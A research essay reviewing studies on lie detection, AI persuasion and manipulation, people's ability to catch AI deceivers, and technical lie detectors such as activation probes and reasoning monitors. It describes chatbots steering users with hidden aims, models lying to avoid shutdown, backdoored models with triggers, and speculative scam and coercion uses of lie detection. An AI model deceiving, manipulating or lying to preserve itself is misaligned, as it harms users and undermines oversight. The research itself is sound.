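A buyer who behaves like the judges in these experiments would gain less from the detector than the table shows. Acting on only 40% of its flags would reduce the gain from 1.2 to about 0.5. A company could avoid that loss by letting software set the offer. An AI negotiator might therefore benefit more from a lie detector than a person using the same one.

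### When both sides have detectors

A detector would not help the seller in this example, because only the buyer's offer matters to the seller. Both sides could benefit from a detector if two traders took turns making the single offer. Whoever receives the offer has a secret limit and lies about it as before, with the same odds and amounts at stake. The table uses the detector that is right 74.4% of the time and shows one trader's average gain per negotiation.

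| | The other trader has no detector | The other trader has a detector |
|---|---|---|
| This trader has no detector | 12.5 | 10.6 |
| This trader has a detector | 13.1 | 11.2 |

Having a detector adds about 0.6 to a trader's earnings, whatever the other trader does. But if both have one, each earns 11.2, compared with 12.5 if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. The traders would have reason to agree not to use detectors, but also to break the agreement secretly.

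The loss comes from the detectors' mistakes. Two perfect detectors would leave each trader with 12.5, as if neither had one, because traders would lose as much when receiving offers as they gained when making them. This holds only if the traders take turns making offers on equal terms. A large employer that sets the wage for thousands of applicants would nearly always make the offer, so giving every applicant the same detector would not cancel the employer's advantage.

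### Believing in a detector

How people use a detector depends on how accurate they think it is, which may be very different from its actual accuracy. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*. Participants guessed which of three contestants was telling the truth about their identity, then saw an AI adviser's guess and could switch to it. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the adviser was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

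The best adviser helped people whether or not they knew its accuracy. The worst was wrong four times in five, and people who didn't know its accuracy did worse with it than they had alone because they expected it to be much better. Telling people its accuracy prevented this. That error rate is extreme, and each version covered only five transcripts, so the experiment shows that misplaced trust can do harm but not how often it would.

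These participants relied too much on bad advice, while those in the experiment by Loconte and colleagues relied too little on good advice, possibly because switching to another contestant in a 1950s game show doesn't feel like accusing anyone. Similarly, the judges who saw von Schenk and colleagues' classifier without asking for it accepted 87% of its "true" verdicts but only 40% of its "lie" verdicts.

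In the piano example, the buyer can lose out by trusting the detector either too much or too little. Suppose the detector is right 60% of the time but the buyer thinks it is right 74.4% of the time. The buyer will offer 70 after every flag and gain an average of 19, less than the 20 available without a detector, and 40% of honest sellers will lose the sale. A buyer who makes the opposite mistake will ignore a useful detector. The viewers in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's experiment thought that about 60% of the program's flags were right, when 75% were. With those beliefs, the buyer would always offer 80.

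The seller's beliefs could matter even more. A seller with a minimum of 70 who thinks the detector is perfect expects an offer of 70 whether they lie or not, so if they dislike lying even slightly, they will tell the truth. The buyer can then offer 70 to everyone who admits to a minimum of 70 and 80 to everyone else, for an average gain of 25. A fake detector that every seller believed in would be worth 5 to the buyer, more than four times as much as a real detector that is right 74.4% of the time. Belief in the polygraph may produce confessions in a similar way. The fake detector would stop working once sellers heard that someone had lied and still been offered 80.

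## Manipulation by AI that reads people or misleads them

People who ask an AI system for advice usually expect honest help, so a hidden motive is harder to guard against than in haggling, where both sides expect some bluffing. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. An AI system that could tell when people were lying might manipulate them more effectively, because it could respond when they were hiding something or only pretending to agree. But AI systems can also mislead people without reading them, so only the additional harm should be attributed to lie detection.

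### Advice with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could talk people into bad choices. The 233 participants considered imaginary problems about either shopping (for a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or clothes) or emotional difficulties, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that looked cheap but came with subscription fees. Participants rated the options out of 10, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, then rated the options again.

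The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o with one of three sets of instructions. The neutral version was instructed to help. The manipulative version had a hidden aim of earning points, with 100 for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third version had the same aim and a list of 11 tactics, including flattery, false urgency and guilt.

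| Chatbot | Shopping: moved to a harmful option | Shopping: moved to the best option | Emotional: moved to a harmful option | Emotional: moved to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The hidden aim increased harmful shifts by about 30 percentage points in both settings, and the list of tactics made no further difference. Of the 154 people who talked to a manipulative version, only 23 (15%) mentioned signs of influence in their comments, compared with 1 of the 79 who talked to the neutral one. Nobody asked them directly, so more may have been suspicious. They also had no money at stake, and might have been more careful with a real purchase.

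In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a Kindle book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
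|---|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought the chatbot was promoting, and their detection score was the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, as most people did. When the chatbot had instructions to persuade but not to hide it, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, though those who did usually named the right books. The warning and labels reduced the chatbot's influence so little that chance could explain the difference.

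Hiding its intent removed about half of the chatbot's effect above the 20% expected by chance. Participants also had little reason to examine the advice closely, because most people in every group would rather have had a $1 bonus than the book they picked.

Researchers gave the AI its hidden aim in both trials, but AI agents have also targeted people without such instructions. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a British government cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

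### False explanations

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when an AI system gives reasons for a false answer. The 1,192 participants rated how true 20 news headlines or trivia statements seemed, saw an AI verdict on each, and could then change their rating. Some saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation. About half of the verdicts were deceptive.

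MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) summarises a study in which nearly 600 people judged headlines. Deceptive AI explanations changed their beliefs more than false verdicts alone, and could be more persuasive than honest explanations. The deceptive explanations had less influence when the reason was logically irrelevant to the headline. Some people who felt confident in their own knowledge were influenced more than others.

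These explanations came from GPT-3, an already old model. The researchers generated them in advance and kept the best, so the AI could not adapt to anybody. One example in the 2024 paper also seems to have its labels swapped. It presents a correct explanation, that an aircraft's black box is bright orange, as deceptive. The mistake may be only in the illustration, and it doesn't affect the headline data, but it would matter if the trivia data had the same error.

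Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested conversations instead of ready-made text. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. When the prompt allowed lying, the models could substantially increase or decrease belief, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the models that promoted a conspiracy as more informative than the ones that debunked it.

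Some of this harm was preventable. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Later corrections also reversed the damage. But these safeguards depend on whoever runs the model, and a manipulator would choose a model without them.

### How far AI can move people

AI systems can now persuade people better than human experts can, at least in written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved them about 13 points further than a chat about something unrelated. Elite debaters, including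 four world champions, moved people 8.3 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and ordinary members of the public 4.7.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI increased the average donation by 21p, and canvassers who had raised money for a living increased it by 7p.

AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down and limited it to messages as short as the debaters', it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false (r = 0.05).

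There is little sign here that reading people mattered. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. However, the persuaders were describing their own methods, and people who listen carefully may still misread what they hear.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

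Covert persuasion may be far weaker than open argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

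This is strong evidence that survey experiments exaggerate the political danger from everyday chatbot use, because people outside an experiment can avoid talking about politics. It doesn't show that covert arguments are weak when people hear them, since someone who seldom mentioned the policy would have heard few of them. Shopping advice is different because the customer raises the subject, and the chatbot only needs to influence one decision.

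Evidence of large effects outside experiments is also scarce. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to this technology, so its effects should be visible by now if it works as well as the experiments suggest. Linch (2026) guesses in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AI's overall persuasive ability is between an average person's and an average professional's. Both arguments are reasonable for public opinion, but they apply less to private manipulation, which may leave no public trace.

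### How a manipulator could use a lie detector

A lie detector might reveal what a person is trying to hide. Suppose a woman tells a heating company's chatbot that she is only comparing prices, when her boiler broke last night and she has a baby at home. A system that recognised the lie could withhold a discount and warn her that only one engineer is free this week. But it might not need a detector, because it could infer much the same from a question about same-day installation.

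Sabour and colleagues gave their chatbots each participant's scores for five personality traits and told the manipulative versions to consider the person's emotions and vulnerabilities before replying. The trial can't show how much reading people contributed to the results, because the neutral version received the same scores and the manipulative versions had a different aim from it. The chatbots also didn't have to discover anything that participants wanted to hide.

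A detector could also help a manipulator repair a false story when the listener begins to doubt it. People often hide their doubts. If a chatbot posing as a bank asks a man to move his savings, he might reply "Fine, I'll do it in a minute" while he looks up the bank's phone number. If the chatbot detected the lie, it could add a reassuring detail before he called.

Llama 3.3 did something similar when it rewrote lies to fool a classifier in the experiment by Pfründer and colleagues. It received a suspicion score after each attempt, which people don't provide, so adapting to human listeners may achieve less. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring made AI much more persuasive than a single generic message.

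The book experiment gives a rough idea of what it might be worth to know who is suspicious. Suppose the chatbot could hide its intent only from the 22.3% of people who would otherwise notice its bias, and persuade everyone else without restraint. If those people respond to each approach like everyone else, the share of all customers choosing a sponsored book would be

0.777 × 61.2% + 0.223 × 40.7% = 56.6%.

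That is 16 points more than if it hid its intent from everyone, and probably no more people would notice. A real detector would make mistakes, so it would add less, but even 8 points would be valuable to an advertiser.

A manipulator could also choose the most trusting targets. Bond and DePaulo found that people differ more in how trusting they are than in how well they detect lies. Choosing targets this way requires detecting trust rather than lies, but a system that analyses someone's messages might attempt both.

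Suppose a scam works on 20% of trusting people and 1% of everyone else, in a town of 1,000 where 5% are trusting. If the scammer contacts people at random, it works on about 2% of them. A detector that tells trusting people from everyone else with 74.4% accuracy would flag 280 residents, and the scam would work on 3.5% of those. Most of the people flagged would not be trusting, but a scammer loses little by contacting the wrong person, so a weak signal can still be useful.

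However, AI makes messages so cheap that the scammer may not bother to select anyone. Writing to all 1,000 people would produce about 20 victims, compared with about 10 from writing only to the flagged residents. Selecting targets is worthwhile when each attempt takes effort or risks a report to the police.

Sabour, Salvi, Hackenburg and their colleagues did not test this in their trials, because they assigned people to conditions at random and the AI could not choose its targets. Sabour and colleagues looked for characteristics that made people easier to influence, such as age, self-esteem and trust in AI. They made 27 comparisons in each of two settings, and two of the 54 results were statistically significant, when chance alone would be expected to produce two or three. With so few participants, they could easily have missed real differences, but a manipulator could not use their results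 to choose targets.

An AI system could also pressure people by claiming to know that they are lying. For example, an insurer's chatbot might tell a claimant that his messages show signs of deception, and that he can avoid an investigation by withdrawing the claim today. Some honest claimants would probably withdraw their claims too.

This threat can work as long as people believe in the detector, even if it is inaccurate, as with the polygraph. Accuracy would still help in the long run, since a company that kept accusing honest customers would lose credibility. Sabour and colleagues left coercive tactics off their list, so their trial provides little evidence about such threats. The closest tactic on the list was undermining people's confidence in their own judgement, which the chatbot with the list used in only 2 to 3% of its messages.

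### What reading people adds

AI can mislead people without detecting their lies. Danry and colleagues used explanations written before the participants arrived, and the AI that beat the debaters was instructed to provide information. A chatbot that manipulates someone therefore hasn't necessarily read them well, and getting better at detecting lies won't necessarily make it more dangerous.

In a direct test, two groups would use the same AI system with the same hidden aim. For one group, the system would receive a detector's real verdicts on what each person said. For the other, it would receive verdicts shuffled between people. If the groups' rates of harmful choices differed by more than chance would explain, the difference would come from the information in the verdicts. If real verdicts raised the rate from 61% to 66%, and each person made one choice, the test would need about 1,450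 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Sabour and colleagues had about 40 people in each group, and each person made three choices.

Experiments that give AI personal data about people are the nearest substitute, and their results are mixed. In a 2025 study of 900 people, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in short debates when it was given details such as the other person's age, education and politics. Without them, it had no clear advantage. But Argyle and colleagues found little benefit from tailoring.

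Researchers in Zurich also found little benefit from tailoring messages when they secretly used AI models to post comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch notes that the AI accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users, and that some falsely claimed to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model had guessed the target's age, sex and politics from their old posts. According to the researchers' unpublished draft, these tailored comments changed minds about as often as generic ones. The invented identities may have mattered more than any information the AI had about its targets.

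The case for worrying about detection rests on more intimate facts than age and politics. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for years may have revealed a debt, an illness or a failing marriage. Knowing which of their reassurances are false ("I'm over him now") could show a manipulator which vulnerability to exploit. Small effects can also matter when many people use a chatbot. If 10 million people used one that shifted opinion on a policy by 1 percentage point, as in the trial by Velez and colleagues, about 100,000 of them would change their answer.

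However, the signals of lying are weak, especially for unfamiliar kinds of lie, and a chatbot that wrongly concluded that a woman still loved her former husband might make her wary. Detecting lies also helps a manipulator only if it changes what the manipulator does. If the best approach is to make 37 claims in 15 minutes whether or not the listener is sincere, detecting the listener's lies doesn't help.

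People may also adapt, although the evidence is mixed. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive, and participants pushed back more. Without such a message, people may be less guarded with AI than with each other. In the experiments in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), every participant talked to a language model, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

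Lie detection probably wouldn't add much to political persuasion, because most people have no reason to hide their opinions from a chatbot and AI already persuades well by supplying arguments. It could add more in debt collection, insurance disputes and romance scams, where a single hidden fact may determine how much someone will pay or put up with. People also have more reason to lie in those settings, so a detector would more often be right when it flagged a lie.

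## Experiments in which people try to catch an AI lying

Bond and DePaulo had data from 24,483 people who judged whether other people were lying, but very few experiments have asked people to judge whether an AI system is lying. The most direct one is a detective game at an Italian science festival, where players were right 56.6% of the time. Other experiments measure something close to lie detection, such as whether people notice that an AI adviser is dishonest or that a chatbot is steering them.

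### What an AI liar lacks and what it offers

A language model has no pulse, sweat glands or face, so a polygraph or camera has nothing to record. Ordinary judges lose little from this, because they detect human lies about as well from a transcript as from video with sound. Researchers can threaten a model in its instructions with consequences for being caught, which may change its answers but won't produce physical signs of fear such as a shaking voice.

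It is more important that AI can invent details without effort, because several of the better methods for catching human liars depend on invention being hard. A chatbot asked where everyone sat in a restaurant can make up a seating plan in a second or two, in as much detail as anyone wants. In the rewriting experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, Llama 3.3 added detail even when its task was to make a true statement look false. Trusting detailed accounts helps with human liars, but it may therefore be useless or harmful with AI.

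People can do things to a chatbot that they can't do to a human suspect. They can ask it the same question 50 times, start a new conversation that contains no trace of its earlier answers, and keep a complete record of what it wrote. Anyone who controls the software can also copy a conversation halfway through and continue each copy differently.

Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, used copies of a conversation to expose lies in a guessing game. A model secretly chose one of four fruits, for example, and answered some yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers then made four copies of the conversation and asked about a different fruit in each. The model should have said yes in exactly one copy. When the instructions gave only the rules, none of the three models ever denied every object. When the instructions added that a "yes" would lose the game, no model denied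 every object in more than 1.3% of games. When the instructions said that a model would be shut down if it lost, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 27%, while GPT-4o never did.

A human player could not have told from a single "no" whether the model was lying, since an honest opponent who had chosen another fruit would say the same. The method works only for questions with a short list of possible answers. A contradiction also does not always prove a lie, because a model that switched fruit in every copy would have broken the rules without misreporting its current choice. Ordinary users can imitate the method by opening several chats, but chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so two chats may disagree even when the model is not lying. Marioriyad and colleagues used settings that removed this randomness.

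Researchers can also check for lying by showing a model its own answer in a new conversation, without the instructions that led to it. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), models rated how likely their own answers were to be correct. They gave their deceptive answers low ratings, both in the original conversation and in a new one. But some models that researchers had trained to answer falsely after a trigger, such as an informal greeting, rated their false answers as probably true.

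Lies are harder to detect for readers who see only the answer. Asad and colleagues also asked models to rate how easily they could defend each answer. When people compared two deceptive answers, they said in 78% of cases that they would be more likely to follow the one the model had rated easier to defend.

### Two suspects, one of them lying

In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), players acted as a detective questioning two chatbots about a crime, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was told always to tell the truth, while the other was guilty and allowed to lie. Both were told to avoid being shut off, which would happen to the one the player found guilty. Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions in Italian, and neither chatbot saw the other's answers.

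Over three days, visitors started 467 games and finished 415. They picked the deceiver in 235 of these, or 56.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin of error is about five points, so the players probably did slightly better than chance. They scored 59.9% on a case about an insulting email, 55.4% on one about stolen bank passwords and 46.7% on one about a villain disguised as a superhero. Chance could explain the differences between the cases.

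A false identity may be a particularly easy lie for an AI system to sustain. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments in which people held short text conversations with a person and an AI system, then decided which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. Passing as human is a special case, because a model can do it by chatting pleasantly and doesn't need to defend an alibi.

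The festival players' strategies did not help them much. In about 65% of games, they asked both chatbots many of the same questions, but this made no clear difference. Players who asked about specific facts, such as access logs, were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for those who didn't. Those who accused a chatbot directly were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the rest. That gap is close to what chance could produce, but an accusation may have let the deceiver respond with a convincing denial. Asking all eight questions was no better than asking fewer.

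Candussio and colleagues then looked for differences between the two chatbots' answers.

| Feature of the answers | Truthful chatbot | Deceptive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers with a hedge such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The researchers trained a logistic regression on these features and the use of ellipses, and it identified the deceiver in 75.6% of games not used in training. The chatbots' questions to the player were the most useful sign, and length was the least useful. A simpler rule, always picking the chatbot that used fewer words, was right 60.8% of the time. That is only four points better than the players, and the researchers chose the rule after seeing the data.

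The regression learned from hundreds of games in which it had the right answers, while a player might see only one, so the players did not necessarily miss something obvious. The chatbots' instructions may also have created some of the pattern. In every case, the deceptive chatbot was told to divert the conversation if the detective asked a particular question, and asking a question back is a natural way to do that. The truthful chatbot was told to explain anything it left out, which takes more words. The regression may therefore have detected the effects of these instructions rather than lying in general, and different instructions might remove the signs it relied on.

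The game also differs from ordinary life in that players volunteered, knew that exactly one chatbot was a deceiver, and had nothing at stake. The deceiver could tell the truth whenever that suited its goal, so some games may have contained few lies to detect.

### Mafia and Werewolf

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared AI and human deceivers in Mafia, a game in which a few secret killers pretend to be innocent while everyone debates whom to eliminate. They ran 35 ten-player games between GPT-4o agents, with two killers in each game, and took transcripts of 28 human games from an earlier study. GPT-4 Turbo then read each game's transcript, with the players' roles removed, and named two suspects. The table shows how often at least one suspect was a killer.

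| Transcript up to | AI players | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% |
| Day 2 | 51% | 57% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 63% |
| All transcripts | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |

The judge named both killers in 8.1% of the AI transcripts and 12.6% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that AI models deceive better than people in this kind of game, but the sample is too small to support that firmly. The overall gap of about six points falls to four after subtracting the score expected from guessing, and it reverses on day 4, although fewer than ten games of each kind lasted that long. The 198 transcripts come from only 63 games, because each game counts once for every day it lasted. Even if every transcript were independent, chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

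The AI games also contained far more text than the human ones. AI players averaged 110 words per message and people about six. Multiplying by the number of messages gives roughly 29,500 words per AI game and 430 per human game. The judge therefore had almost 70 times as much text that might expose the AI killers, but also far more to sort through. It could see votes and accusations too, so its success depended partly on how well the innocent players had identified the killers. No people judged the transcripts, so the experiment can't show whether a human reader would find AI killers harder to catch.

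Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, looked more closely at how AI deceivers talk in Werewolf, a game with similar rules. They analysed 5,404 remarks from 150 Chinese games between 12 models, comparing ordinary wolves, who must hide their role, with ordinary villagers. The wolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing doubt. Three people rated 392 of the remarks without knowing the roles. They gave the wolves higher scores for emotional emphasis, for talking about themselves and especially for explaining themselves too much.

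The wolves in these games and the deceiver in *RogueAI* hedged more than their honest counterparts, so hedging is a plausible but weak sign of deception by AI models with this kind of role. The hedging may come from the role rather than from lying, since wolves know who their teammates are and have different aims from villagers. Cui and colleagues did not check which remarks were false. Word counts can also mislead. The wolves' apparent emotional intensity came almost entirely from one Chinese word meaning "too", which a player might use to call two reports "too much of a coincidence". Given a few labelled examples, five AI judges could tell whether a single remark came from a wolf or a villager 61 to 70% of the time. The human raters never guessed who the wolves were.

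### An adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer

People judge AI systems better when they have evidence to assess. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested this with questions about stories. In one version, an AI consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer, which could be right or wrong, and a human judge questioned it before choosing an answer. In another version, two AI debaters argued for opposing answers. Judges were wrong in 22% of the consultations and 12% of the debates.

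Judges with a single consultant were right 78% of the time, far more often than the *RogueAI* players, but they were choosing an answer rather than deciding whether the AI was lying. They could weigh quotations from the story and use their own sense of which answer was plausible. Their mistakes show that a dishonest consultant is hard to catch because it can quote passages that seem to support the wrong answer and leave out those that refute it. A judge who saw no contrary evidence couldn't tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it. Adding a second AI with a reason to quote the missing passage partly solves that problem.

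*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate had a similar advantage when people judged claims about COVID-19. A lone consultant tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. The title of Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives another reason to keep people as judges. But debate requires a second AI system that argues honestly, and most people who ask a chatbot for advice hear only one side.

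### Tools that warn the user

A program can point out deception during the conversation, so people don't have to notice it themselves. Two experiments in 2026 tested this with manipulation in general, not only lies.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For example, the chatbot might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky investments. After the third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. They then saw labels on suspicious replies and could click to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic behind it and the aim it might serve.

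People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale without the tool, and 3.3 points with it. People with the tool also rated the advice as more biased (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.3) and were less inclined to act on it. They challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages and showed no resistance in about 40%.

This is a large effect, but the warnings relied on information that no real user would have. The chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the tool had access to that choice. When two people tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier agreed with them little more than chance would predict. Every participant also faced a manipulative chatbot. Because no group received the same warnings about an honest one, the experiment can't show whether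 the tool helps people tell good advice from bad or makes them distrust all of it.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) used warnings based only on the text. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot instructed to be manipulative in 10 of its 28 replies. In one, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative. In another, it claimed to have a personal memory, such as the smell of bread. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative. In two of the five groups, an animated dog barked when a classifier detected manipulation.

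| Help that participants received | Manipulative replies flagged | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live warnings they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live warnings that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount. Half the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who received these warnings. Flagging was rare in every group, and 80% of participants flagged no manipulative replies. People flagged invented human experiences most often, but still only 14% of the time, although a chatbot obviously can't have had them. Some participants may have noticed more than they flagged, especially if a warning had already appeared.

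In the group with dismissable warnings, the classifier missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 planned manipulations and raised about 4.1 alarms during the other 18 replies, so about two thirds of its warnings were right. That share would fall in ordinary use if manipulation were much rarer. If 10 replies in 1,000 were manipulative, the same classifier would catch about 9 and wrongly flag about 224, so only 4% of its warnings would be right. Users would probably learn to ignore them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' compliance measure covers only manipulative suggestions, so it doesn't measure how often false warnings put people off good ones.

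### Is an AI harder to catch than a person?

The 56.6% from *RogueAI* looks slightly better than the 54% for human lies, but choosing between two suspects is easier than judging one statement. An accuracy of 54% on single statements corresponds to an effect size of about 0.20. By the formula used earlier for pairs, someone with that ability would pick the liar from a pair

Φ(0.20/√2) ≈ 56%

of the time. The players therefore did about as well with AI deceivers as the average person does with human liars. The same conversion turns the regression's 75.6% into about 69% on single suspects, almost the same as the 68% that Hartwig and Bond estimated for formulas combining cues to human lies. In both cases, people used only a small part of the information available.

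These similar scores don't mean that the two tasks are equally difficult. The human figure averages thousands of speakers, while the *RogueAI* figure comes from one model and three sets of instructions. Candussio and colleagues also didn't try to produce the best possible liar. A fraudster could test many versions of a chatbot on real people, keep the one that fools the most people, and run thousands of copies of it. Human liars can practise, but they can't pass on their skill as easily. Players who learned to watch for hedging and for answering with questions might have scored well above 56.6%, at least against this deceiver, but Candussio and colleagues didn't test such training.

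Ordinary use is probably harder because nobody announces that the chatbot may be lying. Festival players began with a definite suspicion and an honest chatbot for comparison. In the experiments with hidden aims described earlier, only 15 to 22% of people who talked to an openly persuasive or manipulative chatbot showed signs of noticing. Suppose one user in five becomes suspicious, and suspicious users catch 47% of lies, the average rate for human lies. If nobody else catches any, people will catch only

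0.20 × 0.47 = 9%

of the chatbot's lies.

The calculation leaves out the main advantage people have in ordinary life, which is time to check. A user can look up the hotel's reviews or ask a different company's chatbot, and people usually discover human lies through outside evidence too. This works only for claims that someone can check and thinks worth checking. *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 220 people and found that over-simplified and outdated answers were the most common kinds of false information they had encountered from ChatGPT, though the survey could count only falsehoods that people had discovered. People became more cautious after finding such answers, but trusted ChatGPT more when they saw advantages in using it.

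## Technical lie detectors for AI models

A person questioning a chatbot can usually read only what it writes. Researchers have built automated lie detectors that ask the model 50 follow-up questions, read the reasoning behind its answer, or measure its activations while it replies. These detectors work well when researchers tell a model to lie about simple facts, but much less well when researchers train it to hide something, which is closer to the lying that safety researchers fear.

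### How the detectors work

One method ignores the suspicious answer and asks about something else. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023). Suppose a chatbot has just said that Canberra is in New Zealand. The detector continues the conversation with yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with Canberra, on the theory that a model that has just lied will answer them a little differently. For each question, it records

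x = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each reply. With 50 questions, this produces 50 numbers, and a logistic regression turns them into a probability that the earlier answer was a lie. To train the regression, researchers need conversations in which they know that the model lied or was honest.

Some of the questions have no clear answer, and Pacchiardi and colleagues could not explain why these worked on different kinds of model. They tested the method only on question-answering. The best threshold varied between some of their experiments, so anyone using the method needs labelled lies to set it.

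An activation probe measures what happens inside the model. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known version in 2025, and Cooney and colleagues later rebuilt it. Researchers give a model the same simple statement of fact twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. They leave off the last five words and record the activations for the last few pieces of text that remain. Because the statement is identical both times, any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. Training then finds a weight for each activation that helps to separate the two groups. To judge a new answer with n pieces of text, the probe computes

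score = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ)/n,

where h₁ is the list of activations for the first piece, and w·h₁ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The probe flags the answer if its score is above a threshold that only 1% of answers to ordinary requests would exceed.

Cooney and colleagues also built a probe that reads a model's activations as it answers yes or no to the question "did you lie in the last message?" They trained it on conversations in which the model was honest, lied and then confessed, or lied and then denied it. Because the model denied some of its lies, the probe could not succeed just by recognising a confession.

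If a model writes out a chain of thought, another model can read it to check for lies. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro each conversation, including the reasoning but not the instructions that might have told the model to lie. GPT-5.5 Pro rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie. This method would easily catch a model that reasons "the capital is Canberra, but I should say Sydney", but it could miss one whose reasoning never mentions the lie.

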